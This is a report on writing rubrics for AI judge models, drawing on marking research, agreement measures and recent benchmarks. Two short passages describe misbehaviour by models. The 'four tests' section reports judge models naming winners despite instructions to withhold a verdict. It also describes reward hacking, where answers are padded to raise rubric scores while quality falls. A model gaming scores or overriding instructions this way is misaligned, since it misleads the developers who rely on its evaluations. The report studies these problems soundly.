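# Turning reviewers' standards into rubrics that AI critics can use, and what is lost

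## What rubrics and AI critics are

A rubric is a written set of criteria for judging a piece of work, sometimes weighted by importance. Teachers marked essays and exams with rubrics long before AI developers began using them. Developers need to judge many texts that have no single right answer, such as medical advice, legal analysis or reviews of research papers, and they often leave the judging to a language model, a program trained to produce text. An AI critic is a language model that evaluates work and returns comments, scores or a verdict. Developers who give it a rubric hope that it will judge roughly as an expert reviewer would, which depends on how much of the expert's judgment can be written down as criteria.

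The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric by four properties: its criteria are written in plain language, they have an explicit structure, they divide into mutually independent units, and different evaluators can check each unit and get the same result. These properties are better read as aims than as a description. Independence is especially hard to achieve. Another survey, *The Rules of the Game* (2026), points out that the criteria for complex planning tasks are often tightly interdependent, so one mistake makes an answer fail several of them.

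### One answer, graded two ways

Suppose a pupil writes two paragraphs on why Earth has seasons. In the first, she explains that Earth's axis leans, so each hemisphere tips towards the Sun for half the year and gets steeper sunlight and longer days. In the second, she adds that summer is also warm because Earth comes closer to the Sun. That is wrong, because Earth is farthest from the Sun during the northern summer.

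Her teacher reads the answer and gives it 5 out of 10. Researchers call this a holistic judgement, because he judged the work as a whole rather than computing the mark from scores for its parts. If asked why, he might say that the pupil can repeat the point about the tilt but hasn't understood it, since her second paragraph returns to the misconception that her first should have removed.

Now he grades the same answer with a rubric. Each criterion is one property, and he gives 1 if the answer has it and 0 if it does not.

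| Criterion | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Names the tilt of Earth's axis | 3 | 1 |
| Explains how the tilt changes sunlight or day length | 2 | 1 |
| Makes no false claim about the cause | 1 | 0 |

Scoring each criterion separately and then combining the scores by a rule is analytic scoring. The usual combination rule is a weighted sum, divided by the total weight:

score = sum of (weight × criterion score) / sum of weights

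For the pupil's answer this gives (3×1 + 2×1 + 1×0) / (3 + 2 + 1) = 5/6, or about 0.83. The division keeps the result between 0 and 1, so scores remain comparable when one question has six criteria and another has twenty. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for AI systems that research everyday questions, uses this formula with pass/fail criteria and weights that human annotators chose. Some rubrics also have negative weights. In *MoReBench* (2025), which tests moral reasoning, the weights run from +3, for something a response must have to avoid being fundamentally flawed, to −3, for an error that makes the response harmful or invalidates its reasoning. Dividing by the sum of all weights no longer makes sense when some are negative, and a common remedy is to divide by the sum of the positive weights alone.

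The same teacher has given the same answer 5 out of 10 overall and 0.83 by the rubric. Neither number is necessarily a mistake. Under the rubric's weights, a false claim loses a sixth of the marks, but he took off about half in his overall judgement. He could raise the weight of the third criterion, add a criterion about whether the two paragraphs fit together, or drop the weighted sum and let a false claim rule out a good mark. He could also decide that the 5 was harsh. Much of the work of turning a reviewer's judgement into a rubric is finding such gaps and deciding whether to correct the rubric or the judgement.

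A standard, unlike a criterion, is the level of quality that a reviewer requires, whether or not anyone has written it down. A primary-school teacher and a university examiner could both check whether the answer "explains how the tilt changes sunlight", but the teacher would accept "we get more light" while the examiner would want the angle at which the light arrives. The table doesn't specify which level is required. A better-worded criterion could state some of the standard, though the education scholar D. Royce Sadler has doubted that standards can ever be stated in full.

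### What a judge model receives and returns

A judge model is a language model that applies a rubric. A developer can replace the model or the rubric without changing the other, and either can cause an error in the final score.

The judge model receives a text containing instructions, the work, usually the task that the work responds to, and one or more criteria. Some developers add a reference answer or a few graded examples. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit, gives the model one criterion at a time. The model returns "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess", with an explanation of a sentence or two that cites the work, and an ordinary program then does the arithmetic. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Brazilian Portuguese conversations, puts all the criteria into one request and has the model return a yes or no for each, which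 is cheaper than sending them separately.

A developer can also let the judge model combine the criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this alongside the weighted sum in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The model read all the criteria with their importance and returned one rating from 1 to 10. Because the model uses the rubric to make an overall judgement, this isn't analytic scoring, and nobody can see how much each criterion contributed.

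Some critics give scores and others write comments. For the pupil's answer, a scoring critic returns a 0 on the third criterion. A commenting critic might write that the second paragraph has Earth nearest to the Sun in summer, but in the northern summer Earth is farthest away. The pupil can use the comment to correct the answer, and a program can use the scores to rank a thousand answers. Unlike a scoring critic, a commenting critic also has to decide which of the many true things about a piece of work are worth mentioning. Many systems produce both, but the comment isn't necessarily the reason for the score. Rao and Callison-Burch caution that a language model's explanation may be a rationalisation made up after the verdict, and they do not regard it as a replacement for human review.

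### Where developers use rubrics, and why

Benchmarks are the most visible use of rubrics. For *PRBench* (2025), specialists in finance and law wrote criteria for professional questions, and an independent expert then marked agreement or disagreement with each one. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a language model drafted the criteria, domain experts refined and weighted them, and at least one other expert reviewed the result. According to Chen and colleagues, HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, has 48,562 yes/no criteria written by physicians.

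Developers also train models with rubrics, using the score as a reward that the model learns to increase. Gunjal and colleagues did this for medicine and science. For peer review, Chen and colleagues describe ReviewGrounder, a system that builds rubrics from official reviewing guidelines, the paper's content and human reviewers' comments. It uses these rubrics to guide its search for related literature and evidence.

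Before rubrics, developers usually had a model give one score or pick the better of two answers. They complained that a single score comes without reasons, can be influenced by features that have little to do with quality, and doesn't help anyone improve the work. A list of failed criteria at least shows where to start.

There is good evidence for the complaint about irrelevant features. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judge models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown (headings, bullet points, bold type). On a subsample of 30 pairs, four of the five models preferred the markdown version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators preferred it 57% of the time on average. Three models leaned towards longer answers, one was close to neutral on length, and one leaned slightly towards shorter answers. The models were from 2024 and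 2025, and they compared answers without a rubric.

Rubrics may not cure the problem, because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested two models with prompts for concise, default or detailed answers, and the rubric-based scores rose with length in both. Some of that rise may be deserved, since the detailed answers presumably had more in them. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a similar pattern for medical questions. Among answers to the same question judged by the same model, an answer twice as long ranked about 1.3 places better and had a higher rubric score.

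Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, is the exception. Judge models graded answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national examinations, and Lin found that they gave no extra credit for length. But his rubrics usually included the official answer, which mattered more than the criteria. When he removed only the criteria, on a subset of the questions, nothing measurable changed. When he removed the official answer too, agreement among the judge models fell from 0.89 to 0.63, where 1 means they are interchangeable. Most reviewing has no official answer, so his result offers limited reassurance to someone who wants to grade essays or papers.

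Developers also claim that rubrics make judge models more consistent. Malaquias Junior and colleagues had three judge models rank 16 language models. When the judges gave a single score from 1 to 10, the two that differed most agreed on 7 of the 16 places. With yes/no criteria they agreed on 14, and on all 16 after the researchers filtered out weak criteria. The 14 is the safer figure, because the filter drew on results from the same 16 models. The single scores had already produced nearly the same order, with most of the disagreement between neighbours. Judge models can also agree with each other and still disagree with people.

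### Two measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is not enough to compare a judge model with a human reviewer, because it can be high even when the model does not distinguish good essays from bad ones. If the reviewer passes 90 essays out of 100 and the model passes all 100, the two agree on 90% of the essays.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement actually observed, subtracts the agreement to be expected by chance given how often each grader uses each verdict, and divides by the largest improvement on chance that was possible:

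kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. In the example, a grader who passes everything will agree with this reviewer 90% of the time by chance, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0. The correction is often large in practice too. When Rao and Callison-Burch compared two judge models on research reports, the models agreed on 78.5% of the criteria, but kappa was 0.53. For graded scales, a weighted version of kappa counts small disagreements less than large ones.

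Macro F1 also addresses this problem. For each possible verdict, precision is the share of the model's uses of it that were correct, and recall is the share of the cases deserving it that the model found. F1 combines the two into a number that is high only if both are high. Macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over the verdicts, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. The model that passes everything has an F1 of about 0.95 for "pass" and 0 for "fail", so its macro F1 is about 0.47. Kappa and macro F1 both matter in reviewing because the verdict people care about most, such as the rejection of a flawed paper, may be uncommon.

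### Four tests of a machine-usable rubric

A rubric can be clear to the people who wrote it and still be of little use to a machine. In this report, a rubric is "machine-usable" if it passes four tests. A rubric may pass the early tests and fail the later ones.

1. Each criterion can be decided from the work, together with whatever reference material the judge model receives. *PRBench* required each of its criteria to cover exactly one aspect, to be true or false in a way that most readers would agree on, and to contain all the information needed for scoring. "Names the tilt of Earth's axis" qualifies. "Shows real understanding" does not, although it may be closer to what the teacher cares about.

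2. The criteria and the combination rule settle a verdict. Imagine a second pupil who makes no false claim about the seasons but never explains how the tilt changes sunlight. Without weights or some order of priority, the rubric does not determine which pupil did better. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, gave six language models 1,345 such conflicts, with the criterion scores already filled in and an instruction to withhold a verdict. The models named a winner anyway in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. Models with step-by-step reasoning switched on almost never did so in a related trial. Reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the rubric's writer left out, though, and a judge model that picks a winner in such a case has added a value judgement of its own, usually without notice.

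3. The verdict matches that of competent reviewers. This doesn't follow from the test before it. Pan and colleagues took human ratings of paired answers and applied one fixed rule to the criterion scores. When the scores came from the same person as the overall judgement, the rule's verdict contradicted that judgement in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When the scores were averages from other raters, it did so in 28.8%. A program had applied the rule without error both times. Reviewers also disagree among themselves, so the fair benchmark for a judge model is how well one competent reviewer matches another, which is often well short of perfect.

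4. The match survives when someone optimises for the score. That someone may be a pupil who has seen the rubric, or a training procedure that adjusts a model over many thousands of answers. If the score goes up while the quality it stands for goes down, the result is reward hacking. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) traces one route to it: rubrics tend to list many things that an answer should contain and few that it must avoid, because nobody can enumerate all the ways of going wrong, and so answers grow padded and error-prone. The seasons rubric has this weakness. A false claim costs a sixth of the marks, and nine more false claims cost nothing.

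## How much of a reviewer's standard can be put into words

A rubric for essays or research papers can be expected to capture a good part of a reviewer's standard. It will probably still lead to some misjudgements, and adding criteria or lengthening descriptions will fix only some of them. Sadler (2009) argued this in detail in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*. He was writing about university teachers grading essays, reports and designs. Developers now give AI critics the same kinds of work, in which very different responses can deserve the same grade.

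Sadler did not apply his objections to tasks whose criteria fully define quality. If a student has to devise a method for solving a class of technical problems, for example, the teacher can check whether the method works, how efficient it is and whether it handles difficult cases, and may then have nothing left to judge. A rubric writer should find out early whether her task is of this kind.

### What Sadler saw markers do

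Sadler collected six observations about teachers who mark with a fixed list of criteria, and refined them in discussions with academics. He did not count how many essays each one applies to.

Most markers reach a grade by forming a view of the whole work while noting particular strengths and faults, and they settle the criterion scores afterwards. Sadler quotes a 1963 book on school composition in which beginners choose the total first and then spread the points over the categories until they add up. If a developer collects old marking sheets, the criterion scores on them may therefore be little more than the overall grade divided into parts.

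Markers also notice when the two results disagree. A work they consider brilliant may not be outstanding on every criterion, and one that does well on every criterion may still be mediocre. Markers commonly respond by adjusting the criterion scores until the total matches the grade they believe in. Teachers are reluctant to tell students or colleagues they do this, since it looks like fudging, though Sadler found that many would discuss it in a research setting.

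Sometimes the marker can't say what the list left out, but sometimes he knows exactly, because an unlisted property turns out to be decisive for this particular work. Suppose a pupil answering the question about the seasons points out that Australia has Christmas in summer, and asks how Earth's distance from the Sun could explain that. The marker may think this the best remark in the class, but she earns no marks for it under the rubric. If he has promised to use only the listed criteria, he can't reward the remark openly, and if he raises another score to make up for it, he misinforms her about what she did well.

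Sadler's remaining observations are about the criteria. Criteria that look separate on paper can overlap in use. Once a marker has scored "structure" and "coherence", there may be little left for "organisation" to describe. Teachers also use different lists of criteria for the same kind of work and seldom ask whether the lists would produce the same grades. And markers often agree on the grade while disagreeing about the criteria. One might give an essay 8 for argument and 5 for evidence, and another might give it 5 and 8. Both totals are 13, but the student gets opposite advice. Adding scores makes this kind of agreement easy, because many more combinations produce a middling total than a very high or very low one. Agreement on totals is therefore weak evidence that two markers, or a marker and a judge model, are responding to the same qualities in a work.

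### Why more detail does not settle it

Sadler attributes all six to indeterminacy. He calls a system for solving problems indeterminate if it cannot produce complete solutions for a whole class of problems using only its own parts. Here the parts are the preset criteria and the rule for combining them, the inputs are the marker's judgements on the criteria, and the problem is to find the right grade for a complex work. Vagueness is a different fault because more information of the right kind can remove it. For example, a student who asks what "adequate referencing" means can get an answer. Sadler thinks indeterminacy can be resolved only by changing the system or changing the problem.

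Sadler argues against simply lengthening the list, largely because criteria interact. Strong evidence might matter much more in an essay with a surprising thesis than in one with an obvious thesis, and separate scores for evidence and originality don't show this. Six criteria have 15 pairs and over 40 combinations of three or more, and twelve criteria have 66 pairs. A rubric writer can add a criterion for a pair that matters, but the new criterion then forms a pair with each of the old ones. Sadler concludes that the more finely someone divides a judgement, the harder it is to reassemble.

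Longer descriptions have a similar limit. Bloxham's review of research on academic standards, *‘You can see the quality in front of your eyes’*, cites Sadler's 1987 point that more detailed language does not make a fuzzy standard sharp. "Explains clearly how the tilt changes sunlight" could become "explains it so that a classmate could follow", but then the marker has to decide which classmate, and how much that classmate already knows. Bloxham also discusses work on standards for American teachers by Moss and Schutz, who argued that groups seeking consensus tend to produce wording that is too general. Such wording can hide disagreements that come back when somebody has to apply it.

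This argument is a good reason not to expect a complete rubric, but a much weaker reason not to improve an incomplete one. If a rubric for medical advice has no criterion for dangerous omissions, adding one will help, whatever new interactions it creates. A developer also wants to know how many works the rubric gets wrong and by how much, but indeterminacy implies only that it will get some wrong.

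### Six to twelve criteria out of fifty

Published lists for written work commonly contain 6 to 12 criteria. Sadler collected over 50 from such lists and did not think his collection exhaustive, so even a list of 12 includes less than a quarter of the criteria that teachers are known to use. However carefully teachers choose a fixed list, it will omit features that are important in some works.

The loss is smaller than the missing three-quarters suggests, though, because many of the omitted criteria will be minor and others will overlap with criteria on the list. Sadler says that one cluster of criteria can cover the same ground as another without matching it item by item. So a rubric writer has to check coverage by trying the list on actual works rather than by counting criteria.

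Sadler proposes two strict tests of whether a list of criteria covers enough. It does if nobody can find, create or adapt either an undoubtedly outstanding work that does not excel on every criterion, or a work that is clearly strong on every criterion but not of high quality. The seasons rubric fails the second test. The answer "Earth's axis is tilted. This makes the days longer in summer" earns full marks, but a pupil could have memorised both sentences without understanding either.

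The words "create or adapt" matter because past essays were mostly not written to satisfy the new rubric, so searching them may turn up few of the counterexamples that will appear once people write to it. It is better to deliberately write a few bad answers that pass the rubric before anyone relies on it.

The test for outstanding works is stricter than most rubric writers need. If an outstanding essay falls short on one minor criterion and still scores 0.95, little harm is done. Both tests also require someone to judge, without consulting the rubric, whether a work is outstanding or mediocre, and that is the overall judgement the rubric was supposed to replace.

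### How lecturers mark when someone is listening

Sadler drew on conversations, and people do not always mark the way they say they do. For *Mark my words*, Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011) recorded twelve lecturers at two English universities thinking aloud as each graded two essays or similar assignments by their own students. Six of the lecturers worked in teacher education, and the others taught history, English literature, business studies and performing arts. The researchers also interviewed the lecturers afterwards, but the published findings come from the think-aloud recordings and field notes.

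The lecturers almost always reached an overall verdict on the essay, and none of them added up marks for separate elements. They noticed things in the essay, placed it in a band such as "upper second", and then either settled quickly on a mark or went back to check and refine it. Seven of the twelve mentioned criteria aloud. Lecturers mostly used written criteria late, to refine or justify a verdict they had already reached. Four had no written criteria to hand, and two more had them but did not use them to decide the grade. Five of the six who did use them were teacher educators, perhaps because school assessment and inspection had accustomed them to working with criteria.

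Lecturers who consulted criteria while still reading tended to check whether a required element was there, not how good it was. One put a double tick in the margin where a student explained why she had chosen the Vikings as a topic. A rubric of yes/no criteria can reproduce that kind of checking quite well. But two-thirds of the lecturers compared assignments with other students' work, which such a rubric can't easily reproduce. After grading a weak second assignment, one lecturer decided that he had marked the first too low and changed the marks to widen the gap. A judge model given one essay and a list of criteria has no second essay to compare it with. Comparative judgement, a method in which judges repeatedly choose the better of two works, relies on such comparisons.

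The study's twelve lecturers were volunteers, and the sample leans towards the humanities and social sciences. In a group this small, two people more or fewer shift a proportion by 17 percentage points, so "seven of twelve" is not a reliable estimate for universities in general. Bloxham and colleagues acknowledge that giving each lecturer two assignments may have encouraged comparison. They also did not test the quality of the grading, so a lecturer who ignores the written criteria could be marking well or badly.

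Bloxham later worked with Birgit den Outer and others to draw out assessors' unwritten criteria directly. For *Let's stop the pretence of consistent marking* (2016), they interviewed 24 experienced assessors from four disciplines using a form of the repertory grid, a technique in which a person compares several items and says what distinguishes them. The assessors were able to name criteria when they had students' work to compare. But they named different ones, which is a difficulty for a rubric writer, and they also differed in how they ranked the criteria and scored work on them. The researchers examined the historians' answers more closely and identified five factors in the use of criteria that made marking inconsistent, though a subsample from a single discipline can't establish how common each factor is.

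### Polanyi on knowing and telling

Many writers on marking explain the gap between practice and written criteria with tacit knowledge, an idea they take from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with the observation that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". A person can ride a bicycle well with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how she keeps her balance.

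Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two ways of knowing a thing. We can attend to it, which he called focal knowing, or rely on it while attending to something else, which he called subsidiary knowing. A blind man relies on the jerks of his stick against his palm to attend to the object at its tip. For Polanyi, knowledge is tacit to the extent that we can't tell which particulars we are relying on. A reviewer attending to whether a paper is convincing might likewise rely on the tone of a caveat or the absence of an obvious comparison, and be unable to name either afterwards.

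Polanyi also held that nobody can focus on a detail while relying on it to attend to something else. A batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball loses the stroke. Someone who repeats "table" twenty times while attending to the movements of lips and tongue finds that the word loses its meaning. If reviewing works like this, scoring criteria one by one could disturb the judgement that the criteria are meant to describe. But Polanyi said that taking a whole apart, though it makes us lose sight of it, can deepen our understanding if we then put the parts back together.

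His most useful example for a rubric writer is recognizing faces. Any description we can give of a friend, he wrote, will usually fit millions of other people, though we could pick the friend out from all of them at a glance. The British police had a file of 550 facial characteristics, such as sets of eyes, lips and chins, from which a witness chose the closest matches. The file was in effect a very long rubric, but the picture it produced still didn't capture the face and served only as one clue among others.

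How much a rubric's omissions matter depends on the task. A description that fits millions of people may be enough to pick out one person in a room of ten. Similarly, a rubric that omits much of what makes an essay good may still rank four essays correctly, especially if they differ widely in quality. Polanyi asked whether words can convey all that we know, but ranking a few works requires less than that.

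Polanyi called the rules of an art maxims, which can guide people who already have practical knowledge of the art but cannot replace that knowledge (*Personal Knowledge*, 1958, reproduced in the blog post *Resonant Thoughts*, 2020). People acquire this knowledge largely by apprenticeship. The Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* quotes his remark that an apprentice who watches a master picks up rules that the master does not explicitly know. Developers can attempt something similar by showing essays that reviewers have graded to a judge model. The model may then pick up regularities that nobody wrote down, though nobody can be sure they are the right ones.

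### Impossible, case by case, or not yet tried

People who call a standard tacit may mean that nobody could ever state it, that a reviewer can state it only with a particular work in front of her, or that nobody has yet bothered to state it. Writers on marking often fail to distinguish these claims. The blog essay *tacit knowledge* (2020) notes that Polanyi's idea is hard to define except by contrast with what we can tell. How much a reviewer can tell depends on what counts as telling, since a reviewer who may point at examples can tell far more than one who must write a general rule.

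Some knowledge is tacit only because nobody has investigated it yet. Polanyi describes an experiment in which people saw nonsense syllables and always got an electric shock after certain ones. They learned to expect the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when questioned. Once someone had identified the syllables, though, anybody could observe them. Sadler similarly describes teachers gradually identifying and refining the marking criteria now in use, sometimes splitting one into several. If a reviewer's standard is unstated for this reason, more interviews and drafting should help put it into words.

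The remark about Christmas in Australia illustrates the case-by-case claim. The teacher could explain why the remark was good as soon as he had read it, but he could not have listed every good remark in advance. Polanyi argued that definitions of things in the world always rely ultimately on pointing at instances, and that the learner has to work out the meaning from those instances himself. A judge model has to do the same. A rubric writer can make this easier by writing criteria for each task and attaching examples. That takes more work than writing a general rubric, and if she adds criteria after reading the answers, she may be unfair to pupils who could not have known about them.

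The boldest claim is that parts of a standard can't be put into words at all. Sadler thinks that some properties may be impossible to articulate "even in principle". *Conceptual acrobatics*, by Hudson, Bloxham and colleagues, describes a common criticism among researchers that standards have tacit and contextual qualities that make them impossible to codify fully. That still allows for codifying them in part. Polanyi made a stronger claim, but only about knowledge that relies on cues below the level of consciousness. He cited an experiment in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscular twitch too slight for them to feel. They couldn't have described the twitch, but the experimenters could detect it by amplifying the muscle's electrical signals a million times. So even if a reviewer can never state what she relies on, an observer with enough of her verdicts might work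 some of it out.

Failed attempts at writing a rubric seldom show which of the three claims is true. *Applying Sadler's principles in holistic assessment design* (2023) describes an instructor at a Canadian university who tried to write one for a task in which science students analysed the language of their textbooks. The early drafts could not reward sophisticated interpretations without penalising acceptable descriptions too heavily, and the instructor turned to overall judgement instead. Perhaps the standard could not be put into words, or perhaps a rubric with separate levels for description and interpretation would have worked.

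For essays and papers, the case-by-case claim seems to have the best support. Markers readily give reasons when they have the work in front of them, but according to Bloxham's review, some find it hard to explain what they do in general. If a general standard were impossible to put into words, that would explain this pattern, but so would much weaker assumptions.

### Whether giving reasons spoils the judgement

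A rubric writer who asks reviewers for their reasons may change the judgement she is trying to record. The best-known evidence is *Thinking Too Much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), in which students rated five strawberry jams that experts for Consumer Reports had already ranked. The ratings of students who simply tasted the jams had an average correlation of about 0.55 with the experts' ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam, the average correlation was about 0.11.

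In a second experiment, students chose university courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every course on every attribute. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggested that analysing reasons makes people focus on poor criteria, while rating many attributes makes the options look more alike.

Evaluating every option on every attribute is close to analytic scoring, so the result would be worrying if it applied to expert reviewers. There are two reasons to doubt that it does. The students had no training in tasting jam, whereas reviewers explain their judgements as part of their work. The jam experts had also used explicit criteria, rating the jams on listed sensory qualities such as sweetness, evidently without ruining their judgement.

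Later evidence is mixed. Bloxham and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Lane and Schooler in which thinking aloud seemed to make people worse at recognising deep analogies between stories and to draw their attention to surface features. They also cite research on school examiners in which the researchers claimed that thinking aloud did not significantly affect the grades. The jam result is a reason to collect a reviewer's overall verdict before asking for her reasons, but only a weak reason to stop asking for them.

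The twelve lecturers commented constantly on apostrophes, citation style and layout, but mostly tried not to let these affect the grade. One complained that a student had used the space bar instead of the tab key, but said it would hardly change the marks. A developer who weighted criteria by how often reviewers mention them would therefore give layout far too much weight. She couldn't leave out presentation entirely, though, because another lecturer said that a missing bibliography seriously limited the mark of an otherwise first-class essay.

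### Overall judgement has faults too

The marker's overall judgement, so far treated as the standard to match, may not deserve that role. Researchers have documented its failings since the 1920s, and Sadler lists many of them himself. Markers get tired and bored. A mediocre essay gets a lower grade if it follows several good ones. Knowing a student's diligence or personality can affect the grade a marker gives, and so can prejudice about race or gender. Some markers grow steadily more lenient or more severe as they work through a pile.

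Sadler answers that analytic scoring also consists of judgements, only smaller ones, and that there is little reason to expect errors on different criteria to offset each other. This is too pessimistic for random errors. If a marker's errors on six equally weighted criteria are independent and similar in size, the error in the average score is typically about 41% of the error on a single criterion (1/√6). Averaging does not reduce errors common to all the criteria. If a marker likes the student and adds half a mark to every criterion, the average is also half a mark too high. Markers who choose criterion scores to fit an overall impression lose most of the benefit of averaging, because a mistaken impression affects every score.

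A more serious difficulty is that Sadler assumes each work has a "true" appraisal, which overall judgement and analytic scoring are both meant to approximate. He admits that this raises the question of what such an appraisal could be, and eventually answers that the fuller appraisal is the truer one. He therefore thinks a properly made overall judgement has the better claim to be true, because it can take in nuances and relations that a fixed list leaves out.

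But using more information can also make a judgement worse, as when a marker is influenced by how charming the student was in seminars, which no rubric would allow. Sadler would reply that this is not a properly made judgement, but he has no independent way to tell which judgements are, since he accepts that only other subjective judgements can check an overall judgement. In some fields, later outcomes show who was right, and formulas have sometimes predicted those outcomes better than experts, but no later outcome shows whether an essay grade was right.

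In later work Sadler favoured calibration, in which assessors discuss examples of work with other experts until they can consistently reach judgements that competent peers would accept. *Applying Sadler's principles in holistic assessment design* adopts this approach. Calibration gives a better reason to trust a single assessor than experience alone, although a whole group can share a prejudice. In her review, Bloxham argues that written standards misdescribe how academics judge, but that telling students their markers are immersed in the discipline is not good enough either.

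This affects what the rubric writer should do about the seasons answer that got 5 out of 10 from the teacher and 0.83 from the rubric. She can ask several other teachers to mark it without showing them the rubric or the first mark. If their marks cluster around 5, the rubric probably lacks something they all care about, and their comments may show what. If the marks run from 4 to 9, the teachers don't share a standard, and no wording of the rubric will match them all.

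## Getting criteria from reviewers, past judgements or a model

A rubric writer can ask reviewers for their criteria, infer criteria from reviewers' past comments and choices, or have a language model write them from the task alone. Asking takes reviewers the most time, but experts' rubrics have led to much better verdicts than models' rubrics in studies that compared the two. A model can still write a useful first draft for an expert to correct. Whatever the source, the list will probably change once somebody grades real work with it.

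### Asking reviewers

The easiest way to get criteria from reviewers is to interview them without showing them any work to judge. A teacher describing what he wants in an answer about the seasons will probably mention accuracy, clarity and an understanding of the Earth's tilt. An interview like this quickly establishes the uncontroversial criteria, but it is unlikely to produce much more, since some markers find it hard to explain in general terms what they do.

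Having the teacher think aloud while marking real work reveals more. He reads an answer, says what he notices, and gives a mark. The rubric writer then asks whether each thing he noticed changed the mark, because reviewers mention many things that hardly matter to them. The lecturers Bloxham, Boyd and Orr recorded did this with apostrophes and layout.

She can also give him two answers and ask which is better and why. Suppose he prefers the first because "it hangs together". She can rewrite the second so that its paragraphs connect, and show him the pair again. If he still prefers the first, coherence was at most part of the reason. Pairs of answers that are similar in quality are the most useful, because almost any criterion would explain why an excellent answer beats a terrible one. With all these methods, he should give his overall verdict before his reasons.

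A single expert may have eccentric criteria, so it helps to ask several. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used nine expert annotators. For each task, two of them separately wrote a short list of yes/no criteria without seeing any answers, so that they couldn't fit the criteria to answers they liked. A senior reviewer then merged the lists, kept only the criteria that had consensus, and removed any that were subjective, ambiguous or inessential. This produces a dependable rubric, but it can discard something important that only one expert noticed.

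### Criteria drift

A drawback of writing criteria before seeing any answers is that people often discover what they want only by looking at the answers. They need criteria to grade with, but grading leads them to change those criteria. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*.

They observed it in people using EvalGen, a tool they built to check language models' outputs. GPT-4 suggests yes/no criteria, and the user edits them and marks some outputs as good or bad. Meanwhile, EvalGen writes several checks for each criterion and keeps the ones that best match the user's marks. Nine industry practitioners tried it while thinking aloud, mostly on a prompt for extracting the names of people, companies and so on from 100 tweets.

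Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they had not anticipated. They also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the extracted items be proper nouns. Another participant couldn't decide whether the model should be allowed to take a name from a hashtag, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

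Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before people judge the outputs. Their study of nine people working on one task for about an hour can't establish that in general, and criteria may well drift less among reviewers who have graded the same kind of essay for twenty years. But the finding fits Sadler's observation that unlisted properties can turn out to be decisive.

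Drift isn't always an improvement. The participants who went from "all" to "most" may have realised that their first version was unreasonable, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. One way to find out is to ask them whether they would defend the looser version to a colleague who had not seen the outputs.

Later work has taken up the idea. *RubricCraft* (2026) looks for criteria where solutions to a task differ, and names the study of EvalGen as its closest precedent. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a system that keeps adding criteria during a model's training, as comparisons between answers reveal new weaknesses.

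For a rubric writer the practical consequence is to draft, grade a batch, and redraft:

1. Read a sample of works and write a first list. One of the practitioners, who had chosen criteria before grading anything, said afterwards that the tool should force everyone to look at 20 examples first.
2. Have reviewers grade a batch with the list. They give an overall verdict as well, and make a note whenever the two disagree.
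3. Revise the list and regrade the earlier works. One practitioner twice failed outputs he or she did not think were bad, just to stay consistent with earlier grades. Regrading removes the temptation.
4. Repeat with new works until a batch leads to few changes, and keep some works that nobody has used for a final test.

Suppose that in step 2 the teacher reads the remark about Christmas in Australia and adds the criterion "tests an explanation against a counterexample". He then has to recheck the answers he has already marked, since an earlier pupil may have done the same thing less memorably. A rubric for an AI system's outputs may also need another round of revision whenever the developer changes the model, because a new model can have new faults.

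### Inferring criteria from old comments

Many organisations have years of margin comments on drafts, and a rubric writer who uses them needs less of the reviewers' time. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) automates the writing of rubrics from such comments. Each item in its data consists of a document, a passage from it, and a reviewer's comment on that passage.

First, a language model reads the comments and writes an initial rubric. For each criterion, it specifies when the criterion applies, what the concern is, how it differs from neighbouring criteria, and which passages and comments illustrate it. A model then uses the rubric to predict what the reviewer wrote about each passage, and reports which criteria it used. Another model call scores from 0 to 10 how well the prediction matches the reviewer's concern and level of detail. Finally, a model uses these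 results to revise the rubric. It can add a criterion for a concern that the predictions missed, split a criterion that was too broad, or merge two that overlap. The prediction, scoring and revision steps then repeat.

The test is sensible because a rubric that captures what reviewers care about should help predict their comments on documents it was not built from. Most of the gain came from the initial rubric, which raised the average score on new documents across nine tasks from 2.90 without a rubric to 4.66. Refinement raised it to 4.93.

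However, the average overstates how much the method helps with real reviewers' comments. Only two of the nine tasks used comments that had accumulated in real reviewing. Scores on these rose from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays. The gain for proposals is smaller than the variation between repeated runs without a rubric. In the other seven tasks, a language model had written the documents, and the researchers had derived the comments from existing rubrics. Scores on those tasks rose by about 2.4 points on average, but the comments were based on a tidy rubric, which real reviewers may not have.

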